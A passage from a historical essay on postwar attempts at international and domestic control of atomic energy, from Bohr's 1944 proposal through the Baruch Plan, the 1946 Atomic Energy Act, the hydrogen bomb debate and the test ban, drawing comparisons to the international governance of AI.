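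Bohr's proposal depended on timing. The Soviet Union was still an ally in 1944 and would eventually find out about the bomb. If Roosevelt told Stalin during the war, Stalin might take it as a sign of trust, and the two governments could negotiate before anyone had a stockpile. Any offer made after Stalin learned of the bomb from an explosion would look like a threat.

Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so he would have learned more from the message about American intentions than about physics. Ord argues that in hindsight the plan therefore had little downside. He is less sure that it was a good idea given what people knew in 1944, or that it would have done much to avoid the Cold War.

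Ord also overstates Bohr's request. Bohr wanted to tell the Soviets that the project existed and then negotiate, with the exchange of information as part of the eventual agreement. In Ord's account, he wanted to share the weapon with them and develop it with them as partners. Hatz similarly counts Bohr among those who proposed that nations hand over the technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on dangerous work. That idea came from a State Department group in 1946.

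### Hyde Park

Bohr met Churchill three months before he met Roosevelt. Ord reverses the order, writing that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to persuade Churchill, and that Churchill blocked the plan. Ord may be compressing an earlier exchange, in which Bohr's friend Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, raised the subject with Roosevelt early in 1944. Bohr then went to London believing that Roosevelt wanted Churchill's view. Churchill did reject the idea. He expected the bomb to keep the Soviet Union in check and to secure American and British dominance after the war, so he saw no reason to discuss it with Stalin.

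Bohr left the August meeting thinking, as many of Roosevelt's visitors did, that he had made an impression on the President. Roosevelt was known for avoiding disagreement face to face and raising his objections later with confidants. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, Bohr's main effect was to make the President wonder whether he was a security risk.

About three weeks later, on 18 September, Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the bomb at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and agreed an aide-mémoire, a short record of their conclusions. In the first clause they rejected the idea of telling the world about "Tube Alloys", the British code name for atomic work, so that countries could agree on how to control it, and decided to keep the matter secret. They also called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Bohr had suggested informing only one ally,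 so Roosevelt and Churchill were the first to distort his proposal as well as the ones who rejected it.

They guarded the document closely, and even Stimson later had to ask the British for a copy. Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, told him that a special section of the Air Ministry had photographed it and a trusted officer had flown it out. Twelve days after the Hyde Park conversation, Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum recommending nearly the opposite policy. They thought other countries could catch up within four years and that nobody could monopolise the raw materials. They proposed sharing the science with everyone, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections.

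Roosevelt may have been sincere with Bohr in August and then given way to Churchill in September. Some historians think Churchill strongly influenced his atomic diplomacy. The evidence is limited. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks says that its editors found very few official papers and had to draw partly on a memoir by Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief of staff. Still, a document that Roosevelt initialled is better evidence of his policy than a visitor's impression of his mood. Ord's version should say that both leaders refused. The correction matters for the lesson because Bohr faced a joint policy, which Roosevelt had followed since the Quebec Agreement. One more good meeting might have been enough if Churchill alone had stood in the way.

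### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

Hiroshima changed some officials' minds. Byrnes had told Szilard in May 1945 that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage. As secretary of state he found that it did not, and in December he took up Bush's plan for control in stages. The United Nations would first spread basic scientific knowledge and then carry out inspections. In the last stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy that same month.

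In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out what the United States should propose there. Acheson's committee gave the problem to consultants who included Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Their March 1946 report was the most detailed plan for international control that anyone in the American government produced.

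The consultants judged that inspection was not enough. The same uranium plant can feed a power station or a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant has to work out what its owners intend. The consultants proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own and run every uranium mine and refinery and carry out every other activity with a military use, leaving the harmless work to national governments. Nobody would then need to judge intentions, because any such mine or plant run by anyone else would be a violation in itself.

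The authority would also do its own research, including on weapons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the reason was that the authority's staff would otherwise not know enough to recognise a new threat. The authority would spread its reactors and factories among many countries in a "strategic balance". If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have a large lead.

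Countries would disclose their facilities and hand them over in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs last. The consultants did not say when it would stop making new ones, and they did not set any punishments. They relied on openness and early warning, an approach Wellerstein traces largely to Oppenheimer.

The report was the scientists' largest contribution to postwar policy, and it included a scientific mistake. The authority it proposed would supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel that could not be made into a bomb. No such fuel was possible, though people at the time believed it was. Scientists outside the government might have examined the report more closely if they had not spent most of their effort that year on the fight in Congress over domestic control of atomic energy.

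### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and got the power to rewrite it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan of his own.

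| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Penalties | None fixed in advance | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Veto in the UN Security Council | Left open | No veto on atomic matters | Veto on all atomic matters |
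| First step | Disclosure in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over last | Handed over last | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch cared most that none of the five permanent members of the Security Council be able to veto punishment for breaking the treaty. Several Americans, including Acheson, thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, without the Council's approval. Baruch had told the public so often that removing the veto was essential that he had left himself little room to compromise.

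The order of steps in Baruch's plan did more harm. Henry Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to negotiate with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking Stalin to reveal this information before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

Ten countries voted for the plan in December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was generally understood as a veto.

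### Why it failed

Baruch gave Stalin good reasons to reject the American proposal, but Stalin would have had some anyway. One explanation for the failure blames Baruch for making a generous plan harsher and choosing a first step that benefited only the United States. The earlier Acheson–Lilienthal plan, however, also let the United States keep its bombs until the end of the process, and it would have put foreigners in charge of Soviet mines.

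Another explanation is that the Americans were not trying very hard. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four, as Bush and Conant had estimated. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union was doing the same, and it also hoped to learn about the American programme.

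Many historians think Stalin would have rejected any plan. He committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. Recollections this late can be unreliable, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, but Gromyko's account fits what Stalin did. It is weaker evidence about Bohr's proposal, which came a year before Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority.

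Inspection posed a problem that better intentions would not have removed. To be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb project, the Americans needed to look almost everywhere. Inspectors with that much access would also have learned where the important plants were, and so where to bomb. The Soviets had reason to fear this. Several American air force generals favoured preventive war in these years, and even Bertrand Russell, who would later sign a manifesto against nuclear war with Einstein, called for the United States to threaten it. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The Americans also had something to hide, since they owned only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

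Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think control could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, for example if Stalin had died in late 1945 or if both countries had possessed similar forces. That seems right for 1946. The strongest cause was probably Stalin's decision to build a bomb, though American policy gave him little reason to reconsider it.

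### A near miss or an impossibility

The idea went far enough to give some support to the claim that international control nearly succeeded. Within eight months of Hiroshima, a group of officials and physicists had proposed that the United States give its uranium plants to the UN, and a version of this became government policy. But it is hard to blame the plan's later failure on poor advocacy, because the scientists had won the argument in Washington, at least formally, and better speeches would not have changed the reasons it failed.

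*The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog essay about AI by Signore Galilei, comes closer to treating international control as impossible. It also appeared on LessWrong as *you need to know about the baruch plan*. The essay fairly describes the Soviet complaint that Moscow was to accept intrusive inspections in return for "a pinky promise" that America would disarm later. It concludes that the best people can negotiate in the best faith and still achieve nothing. But neither government was negotiating in the best faith in 1946, so the case can't show that good faith fails. The essay's other conclusion, that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, is better supported.

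*Cold War to Code War*, a paper by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure of international control on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even for humanity's good. It calls the power that countries give up in arms control "largely symbolic". Stalin would have given up real power, because Baruch's first request was for a map of the Soviet Union's uranium deposits.

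One failure also cannot prove that control is impossible. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they are working from a single case, whose outcome one large shock might have changed. They advise looking at how people reasoned and reacted along the way instead of relying on the outcome. American legislators took a similar view in the early 1970s. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* appeared, its sponsors offered the history as preparation for a second round of talks with Moscow on limiting nuclear missiles, because they thought the reasons for the failure would help the negotiators.

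### Two readings for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study for people who may have to govern AI. They find it "amazing" that the 1946 debate got as far as it did, and conclude that an alarming technology can make extreme proposals respectable for a while. Support for such proposals is fragile, because much of it comes from people who want something else, such as public credit or control of the issue within the government. They also suggest looking for allies among officials about to leave office. Stimson had little to lose when he made his strongest appeal for control in September 1945, just before he retired.

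Zaidi and Dafoe were cautious about applying lessons from the Baruch Plan to AI. Private companies lead AI development, knowledge about it is widely spread, and its dangers are less visible than the destruction of a city. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back, but nobody knows of a similar point for AI. They thought the situation in 2021 was easier in one respect, because the great powers seemed less directly opposed than in 1946.

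RAND's *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance*, a 2025 study by Benjamin Boudreaux and three co-authors, puts more weight on fairness. As Hatz reports it, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. By contrast, they say, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

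The two studies differ on how much a better offer would have achieved. If unfairness was the main problem, negotiators can address it, but Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence suggests that Stalin would still have wanted the bomb under a fairer plan. The studies agree that the balance of power matters, because a bargain is easier to design when both sides have similar things to give up. Boudreaux and his colleague Edward Geist have kept working on the problem. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), they and three co-authors call for a global security architecture that would keep competing powers stable enough to build a world in which people can live with AI.

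### An atomic energy agency for AI

Proposals for international control of AI are usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Three leaders of OpenAI suggested a similar agency in 2023. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) reports that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. In reply, Hassabis called for an international institution and pointed to the IAEA.

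Unlike the agency that Oppenheimer helped to design, the IAEA owns no mines and makes no fuel for the world. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) lists its main powers as inspecting facilities, checking that countries comply, and reporting violations to the Security Council. Its board has 35 members, 13 chosen for their nuclear capability and 22 elected. The agency therefore depends on inspection, which the consultants of 1946 thought inadequate, and reports to a body that still has the veto Baruch wanted to abolish. Governments accepted the IAEA because it required much less of them than the 1946 proposals would have. An "IAEA for AI" built on this model could report violations but would have to rely on governments to act on them.

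Some proposals are closer to the original. Hatz describes a 2024 paper in which Nicholas Emery-Xu and two co-authors revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and admit that no modern body comes close to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty to postpone AI that would surpass people at every mental task. The treaty is as ambitious as the plans of 1946, but a government backed those plans, and the treaty's authors concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

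Critics often say the will to control AI internationally is missing because AI has had no Hiroshima to unite the world. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates support her, since the 1946 plan for international control failed while the shock was still fresh. The IAEA was not founded until 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not signed until 1968.

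The plans of 1946 also dealt with uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and detect by their radiation. In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn contrast these finite materials with AI, which consists largely of knowledge that people can copy. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chips used to train large models. Few factories can produce these chips, so an agency could count them as the factories make them. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz reviews, thinks checks on chips could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons.

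Counting chips is still a weaker form of control than counting uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so they are easier to hide, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. A trained model can also be moved off the chips that produced it. If someone releases its weights, an agency that has accounted for every chip used in training will have missed the most important transfer. Girish Sastry and co-authors, who favour controls on chips, acknowledge that the nuclear case has no equivalent to this.

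In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output, so he expected a long monopoly. But low-grade ore is common, and the Soviet Union found enough of it. An AI agreement that relies on control of a few chip factories could likewise fail if another country learns to build its own, or if developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Some researchers hope to base verification on a technical way to tell safe systems from dangerous ones, much as others once hoped for denatured fuel. The new hope may turn out better, but negotiators should check that such a method works before they sign an agreement that depends on it.

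Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the best model for governing AI depends on how it develops. If dangerous AI requires large resources and physical assets that an agency can monitor, a structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If AI becomes dangerous and easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) raises the related question of whether AGI will upset the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive capabilities to more actors. An agreement between two governments would help much less if many actors had those capabilities.

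Negotiators on AI might have an advantage over Baruch and Gromyko, because two countries with comparable AI systems could give up similar things at the same time. In 1946 only one side had the weapon, so any order of steps left one of them exposed. But in a model of technology races by Eoghan Stafford and co-authors, which Hatz also reviews, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous to each other, so the parity that makes a fair bargain possible may also leave less time to reach one.

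## What the scientists won and lost after the war

While international control was failing at the United Nations, many of the same scientists helped defeat a bill in Congress that could have left atomic research under military control. They then helped pass a law that put it under a civilian commission. This was the scientists' clearest success, although Congress added secrecy rules that they had opposed. Writers on AI who cite the Manhattan Project often end their account at Hiroshima, and so omit both the success and the secrecy rules.

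### The May–Johnson bill

For two months after Hiroshima, the project's scientists said little in public. Szilard wrote that December that the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve". On 3 October 1945, Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced a bill on atomic energy that the War Department had drafted with the Interim Committee. Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

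*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), an undergraduate thesis on the scientists' movement, describes the terms of the May-Johnson bill. A part-time commission would take custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information. It would have full power over research on any scale that involved fission or turned one element into another. A full-time administrator and a deputy would run it day to day, and either could be a serving officer. Anyone who broke a security rule would face up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, rising to thirty years and $300,000 for passing on secrets with intent to endanger the country.

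Drueding does not think the bill was an open attempt by the Army to keep control, since it neither required nor barred officers in the top posts. Scientists at the Met Lab assumed the worst, that an Army man would be administrator and a Navy man his deputy. They were more troubled that the bill had almost nothing on peaceful uses and made no allowance for an international agreement. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, thought a foreign scientist would conclude from it that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way."

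### How they lobbied

May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard Groves, Bush and Conant, who all supported the bill. At about the same time Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago, and the newly formed Atomic Scientists of Chicago met that evening to discuss it. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill. Compton, the fourth member of the Scientific Panel, did not sign. Herbert Anderson, who had measured graphite with Fermi in 1940, wrote to a colleague that his confidence in all four was shaken and that he believed "these worthy men were duped".

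The scientists' wartime experience seems to have shaped their response to the bill. The Army had kept those at Chicago and Oak Ridge from discussing their work across departments, and they were the quickest to object. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted on open discussion within the laboratory, and his staff were more willing to believe him when he told them that he was improving the bill and that public opposition would do harm.

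By 15 October several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel. Their complaints helped win a second day of hearings, on 18 October, at which Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill and Compton criticised its security rules. Oppenheimer supported it, though TIME's *Terribly More Terrible* described his support as half-hearted. He told one congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill", meaning that a wise commission would have a free hand. Opponents could have cited the same broad powers as a reason to reject the bill.

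At the end of October, scientists from every major project laboratory founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. The federation had a small office and one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Most of its delegates in Washington were around thirty years old. They visited members of Congress, wrote for newspapers and magazines, and worked with the League of Women Voters, women's clubs and a large trade union federation. The Chicago group recruited the law professor Edward Levi, according to the Nuclear Museum. In December, its members started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, edited by Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped write the Franck Report.

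*A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), the standard history of the movement, says the scientists mainly argued that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation.

The House committee, "flooded with scientists' protests" according to TIME's *The Guilty Men*, began to rewrite the bill. In early November the administration began withdrawing its support, and by December the Senate would not discuss the bill.

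The scientists had help from Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, who delayed the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre, according to Atomic Archive, and from John Snyder, a senior official, who gave Truman a list of its faults. But the scientists had been making Snyder's main points for weeks, that the bill neglected peaceful research and that a good law needed scientific advice. The bill had started with the support of the President, the Army and three of the four members of the Scientific Panel, and its sponsors had planned only one day of hearings. It would probably have passed if nobody had objected. Because we know what the officials intended and that they did not get it, the evidence that the scientists changed the outcome is much better here than for anything they tried during the war.

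Smith was close to the people she wrote about, having taught school at Los Alamos and worked as an assistant editor of the *Bulletin*. Drueding relies on her book for most of the detail but often finds it uncritical. But a legal scholar writing in 1948, quoted by the National WWII Museum, also judged the scientists "a major political factor" in the legislation.

### From McMahon's bill to the Act

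Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy. The physicist Edward Condon advised it, and scientists taught the senators some nuclear physics. By January 1946 McMahon had a bill that met nearly all the scientists' objections, and Truman publicly backed its civilian commission.

On 16 February news broke that Canadian police had arrested 22 people on charges of passing information to the Soviet Union, some of it about the bomb. Letters to Congress in support of the bill almost stopped. Groves blamed leaks on "loose talk among irresponsible scientists". In March Vandenberg proposed a military board with access to every matter before the commission. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington, won the support of Army chief of staff Dwight Eisenhower, and negotiated narrower wording with Vandenberg.

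The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House added 71 amendments and passed it by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July. A joint committee dropped the House's plan to put officers on the commission but kept much harsher penalties. Truman signed the Act on 1 August. In the table, the details of the two bills come from Drueding, and the details of the law come from the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946).

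| | May–Johnson bill | McMahon's first bill | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Part-time commission, full-time administrator and deputy | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time commissioners |
| Military role | Officers may hold the two top posts | No formal role | A liaison committee, which can take disputes to the President through the service secretaries |
| Information | The commission may ban any release | Open unless the commission restricts it | Restricted unless the commission releases it |
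| Heaviest penalty for passing secrets | 30 years and $300,000 | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death |

### The price

The last two rows of the table show how much the scientists lost. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. A physicist's new result could therefore be secret from the moment of discovery. Congress also raised the maximum penalty from the thirty years in the May–Johnson bill to death or life imprisonment, though a court could impose either only if the jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone the commission hired.

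Congress also banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It forbade the commission to give fissionable material to foreign governments. Britain, a partner under the Quebec Agreement, lost its access and built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Scientists who had argued for more openness between nations had helped to pass the law that imposed these restrictions.

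Weapons production continued after the war. Congress authorised the new commission to make atomic bombs with the President's consent, which he had to give at least once a year, and made "the common defense and security" the law's paramount aim. The law put civilians in charge of the plants but did not set how many bombs they made. But according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Truman's administration feared that the military might use the weapons prematurely, so the commission kept custody of almost the entire stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly all of it.

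The Atlantic is one of the few outlets to include this campaign in an argument about AI. Hansen's essay there fairly credits the scientists with rallying support for a civilian agency accountable to the President and Congress. It also says they wanted to free science from official secrecy, but leaves out that the Act creating the agency made much of that secrecy permanent. The National WWII Museum goes further, writing that the restrictions on sharing knowledge "were relaxed", which is hard to reconcile with section 10 of the Act.

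Some of the campaigners were soon disappointed. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the physicist Louis Ridenour, who had worked for McMahon's bill, wrote angrily to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, in 1948. He thought the commission was afraid of upsetting conservatives in Congress and the armed forces. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement had growing trouble getting security clearances, and by 1950 the movement was short of money and almost finished.

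### The hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act gave scientists a formal way to advise the government, through a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians whom the President appointed. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the committee about the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would ignite deuterium. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting, and seven other members attended, including Conant, Fermi and Rabi.

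The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and saw no upper limit to its power, because deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. Six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

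Fermi and Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to a pledge that other nations would be invited to join. Such a pledge might avoid the inspection problem of 1946, because a country building the bomb would have to test it, and others could probably detect the test without inspectors.

In the same report, the committee recommended producing more fissionable material and doing more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not against nuclear weapons in general. The physicist Herbert York stresses this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) and notes that production then increased substantially.

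Lilienthal agreed with the committee, but McMahon, the scientists' ally in 1946, now wanted the Super, as did Teller, Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949), Strauss quoted the Scientific Panel's June 1945 advice that fusion reactions were among the most important subjects to study. Two of the panel's four members, Oppenheimer and Fermi, now sat on the committee that opposed the Super.

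Strauss had found a real weakness in the scientists' changing positions on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) rejects the usual picture of two fixed camps. Oppenheimer and Fermi endorsed the Super during the war, then, with Lawrence, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945. Fermi supported it again from 1947, and Oppenheimer and Conant, with some doubts, backed the Atomic Energy Commission's work on it until September 1949. Of the leading figures, only Teller kept roughly the same position throughout.

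On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The committee's advice had delayed his decision by a few months at most. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons.

Unlike Szilard's petition, this advice reached the President. In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told him that they could not settle the matter themselves and cited the committee's views. Truman had scientists on both sides and chose between them, so it is inaccurate to say that he ignored them. The committee had also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but the debate stayed secret until he had decided. The committee's members therefore could not go to the newspapers or the women's clubs as the campaigners of 1945 had. Publicity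 might not have helped them anyway, given the alarm after the Soviet test.

### The test ban

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 made radioactive fallout a public issue. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. That summer, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and outlined a network of stations that could detect tests. Informal contacts such as the Pugwash conferences also helped. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

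The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* calls the scientists' role in limiting tests essential. That seems right about the evidence on fallout and the methods of detection, which governments could not have produced without them. The 1963 test ban treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on inspections, whereas tests in the air could be detected from far away. But the scientists' work does not explain why the treaty was signed when it was. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments into wanting an agreement. Some scientists also fought the treaty, and Teller testified against it in the Senate. The treaty restricted its signatories little, since the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963, underground.

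*Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a note on the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, presents a sceptical view of the scientists who worked on arms control. Wilson argues that Cold War experts gained money and power by advising the government, campaigning for arms control in public and working for weapons-makers in private. Their technical advice could still have been right, but this makes their influence a less flattering precedent, particularly for researchers paid by AI companies.

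### Why some campaigns worked

| | Petition, 1945 | Atomic energy law, 1945–46 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Test ban, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public standing | None, as the project was secret | Very high | High, but of little use in a secret debate | High |
| Free to speak | No | Yes, within security rules | No | Mostly |
| Who decided | Officials, in secret | Congress | The President, after a secret debate | Three governments, then the Senate |
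| Allies in office | None who could deliver it | McMahon and others | Lilienthal | President Kennedy |
| Specific demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the government had to give up | Use of the bomb, until it met conditions | Army control | A new weapon | Tests above ground |

All four campaigns made a specific demand, so a lack of one cannot explain why two of them failed, although vagueness about inspection did hurt Bohr's proposal. Agreement among scientists was not decisive either, because the May–Johnson bill failed even though the best-known physicists in the country supported it.

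Freedom to speak mattered more. The group of scientists was largely the same in October 1945 as in July, but by October the public knew who they were and they could appeal to it. They also had a bill to attack. Stopping a bill in Congress is easier than starting a policy, since a single committee or senator can delay a bill. When the scientists later supported a bill of their own, they had to accept amendments they disliked.

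The difference in the table's bottom row may matter most. Both successful campaigns left the government free to keep building bombs, while both failed campaigns asked it to hold back a weapon it wanted. Secrecy was also present in both failures, and four cases are too few to separate the two effects. Still, the 1946 Act is not evidence that scientists can stop a weapon.

### Powerless or influential

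Posner writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists had deep concerns almost from the outset but "felt impotent" and lacked the authority to impose limits. This fairly describes Szilard in the summer of 1945. It does not fit most of the war, since according to Galison and Bernstein, virtually no scientist challenged the bomb's development until Germany's defeat. It also leaves out the autumn of 1945, when scientists with no more formal authority than before helped defeat a bill the President had endorsed.

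The summary of the Common Dreams essay takes the opposite view, that scientists "possess considerable influence and agency". Scientists did influence who would run atomic energy and, later, where governments could test nuclear weapons. The official advisers had much less influence over whether the United States would build a more powerful bomb. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion from Rhodes's book. Tallarita finds that AI developers give some of the same reasons for continuing as the physicists did, and expects that someone will build superintelligent AI if it is feasible. The postwar victories do not refute this, because none of them stopped a weapon, but they do show that scientists can affect the rules under which a government develops one.

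A 2025 dispute over American state laws resembles the campaign against the May–Johnson bill more than it does the petition. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. State attorneys general from both parties and child-safety groups lobbied against the clause, and Amodei criticised it in the *New York Times*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Like the opponents of May–Johnson, the clause's opponents had a bill to stop, a single demand and allies in office. But AI researchers were only a small part of the coalition, so the result is better evidence that the method works than that scientists have influence. The victory was also incomplete, because in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

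Alex Turner tried both approaches at Google in 2026. His internal proposal on military contracts resembled the petition, but the legal brief supporting Anthropic was closer to the 1945 lobbying, because it was a public document addressed to a court with a case to decide.

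## Oppenheimer as an example in AI arguments

J. Robert Oppenheimer took part in most of the episodes described so far, and not always on the same side. He ran the laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945 he and the rest of the Scientific Panel advised direct military use against Japan, and soon afterwards he talked Teller out of circulating Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. In 1946 he did much of the thinking behind the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international control. He opposed an all-out hydrogen bomb programme in 1949, and in 1954 the government revoked his security clearance.

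Writers can present Oppenheimer as a prophet by starting his story in 1946, or as a willing weapon-maker by ending it in August 1945. But arguments about AI draw more on a few famous remarks than on the historical record.

### "Technically sweet"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. When people asked how he could work on something so risky, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer, saying that when people come across something "technically sweet", they "go ahead and do it". He no longer says this, according to McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

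Oppenheimer made the "technically sweet" remark in April 1954, at the hearing on his clearance, while explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb. He added that with the atomic bomb, too, people had argued about its use only after the technical success. He returned to the phrase three days later, in testimony reprinted in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002). He said the 1949 design was "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so people could argue that they would not want the bomb even if they could have it. The 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the weapon. The remark is a poor justification for anyone else's work, because he was describing how he came to drop his own resistance.

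Oppenheimer's resistance to the hydrogen bomb had never been absolute. About a week before his committee met in October 1949, he wrote to James Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He doubted that "the miserable thing" would work, or could reach a target except by ox cart. His worry was that Congress and the military had seized on it as the answer to the Soviet bomb.

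In another exchange at the hearing, Gordon Gray, who chaired the board, asked Oppenheimer when his moral objections to the hydrogen bomb had developed. Oppenheimer answered that they arose once he saw that "we would tend to use any weapon we had". Gray asked whether he distinguished sharply between developing a weapon and committing to use it. Oppenheimer thought the distinction was sharp, "but in fact we have not made it". A developer who builds a dangerous AI system and trusts somebody else to decide later whether to use it relies on the same distinction.

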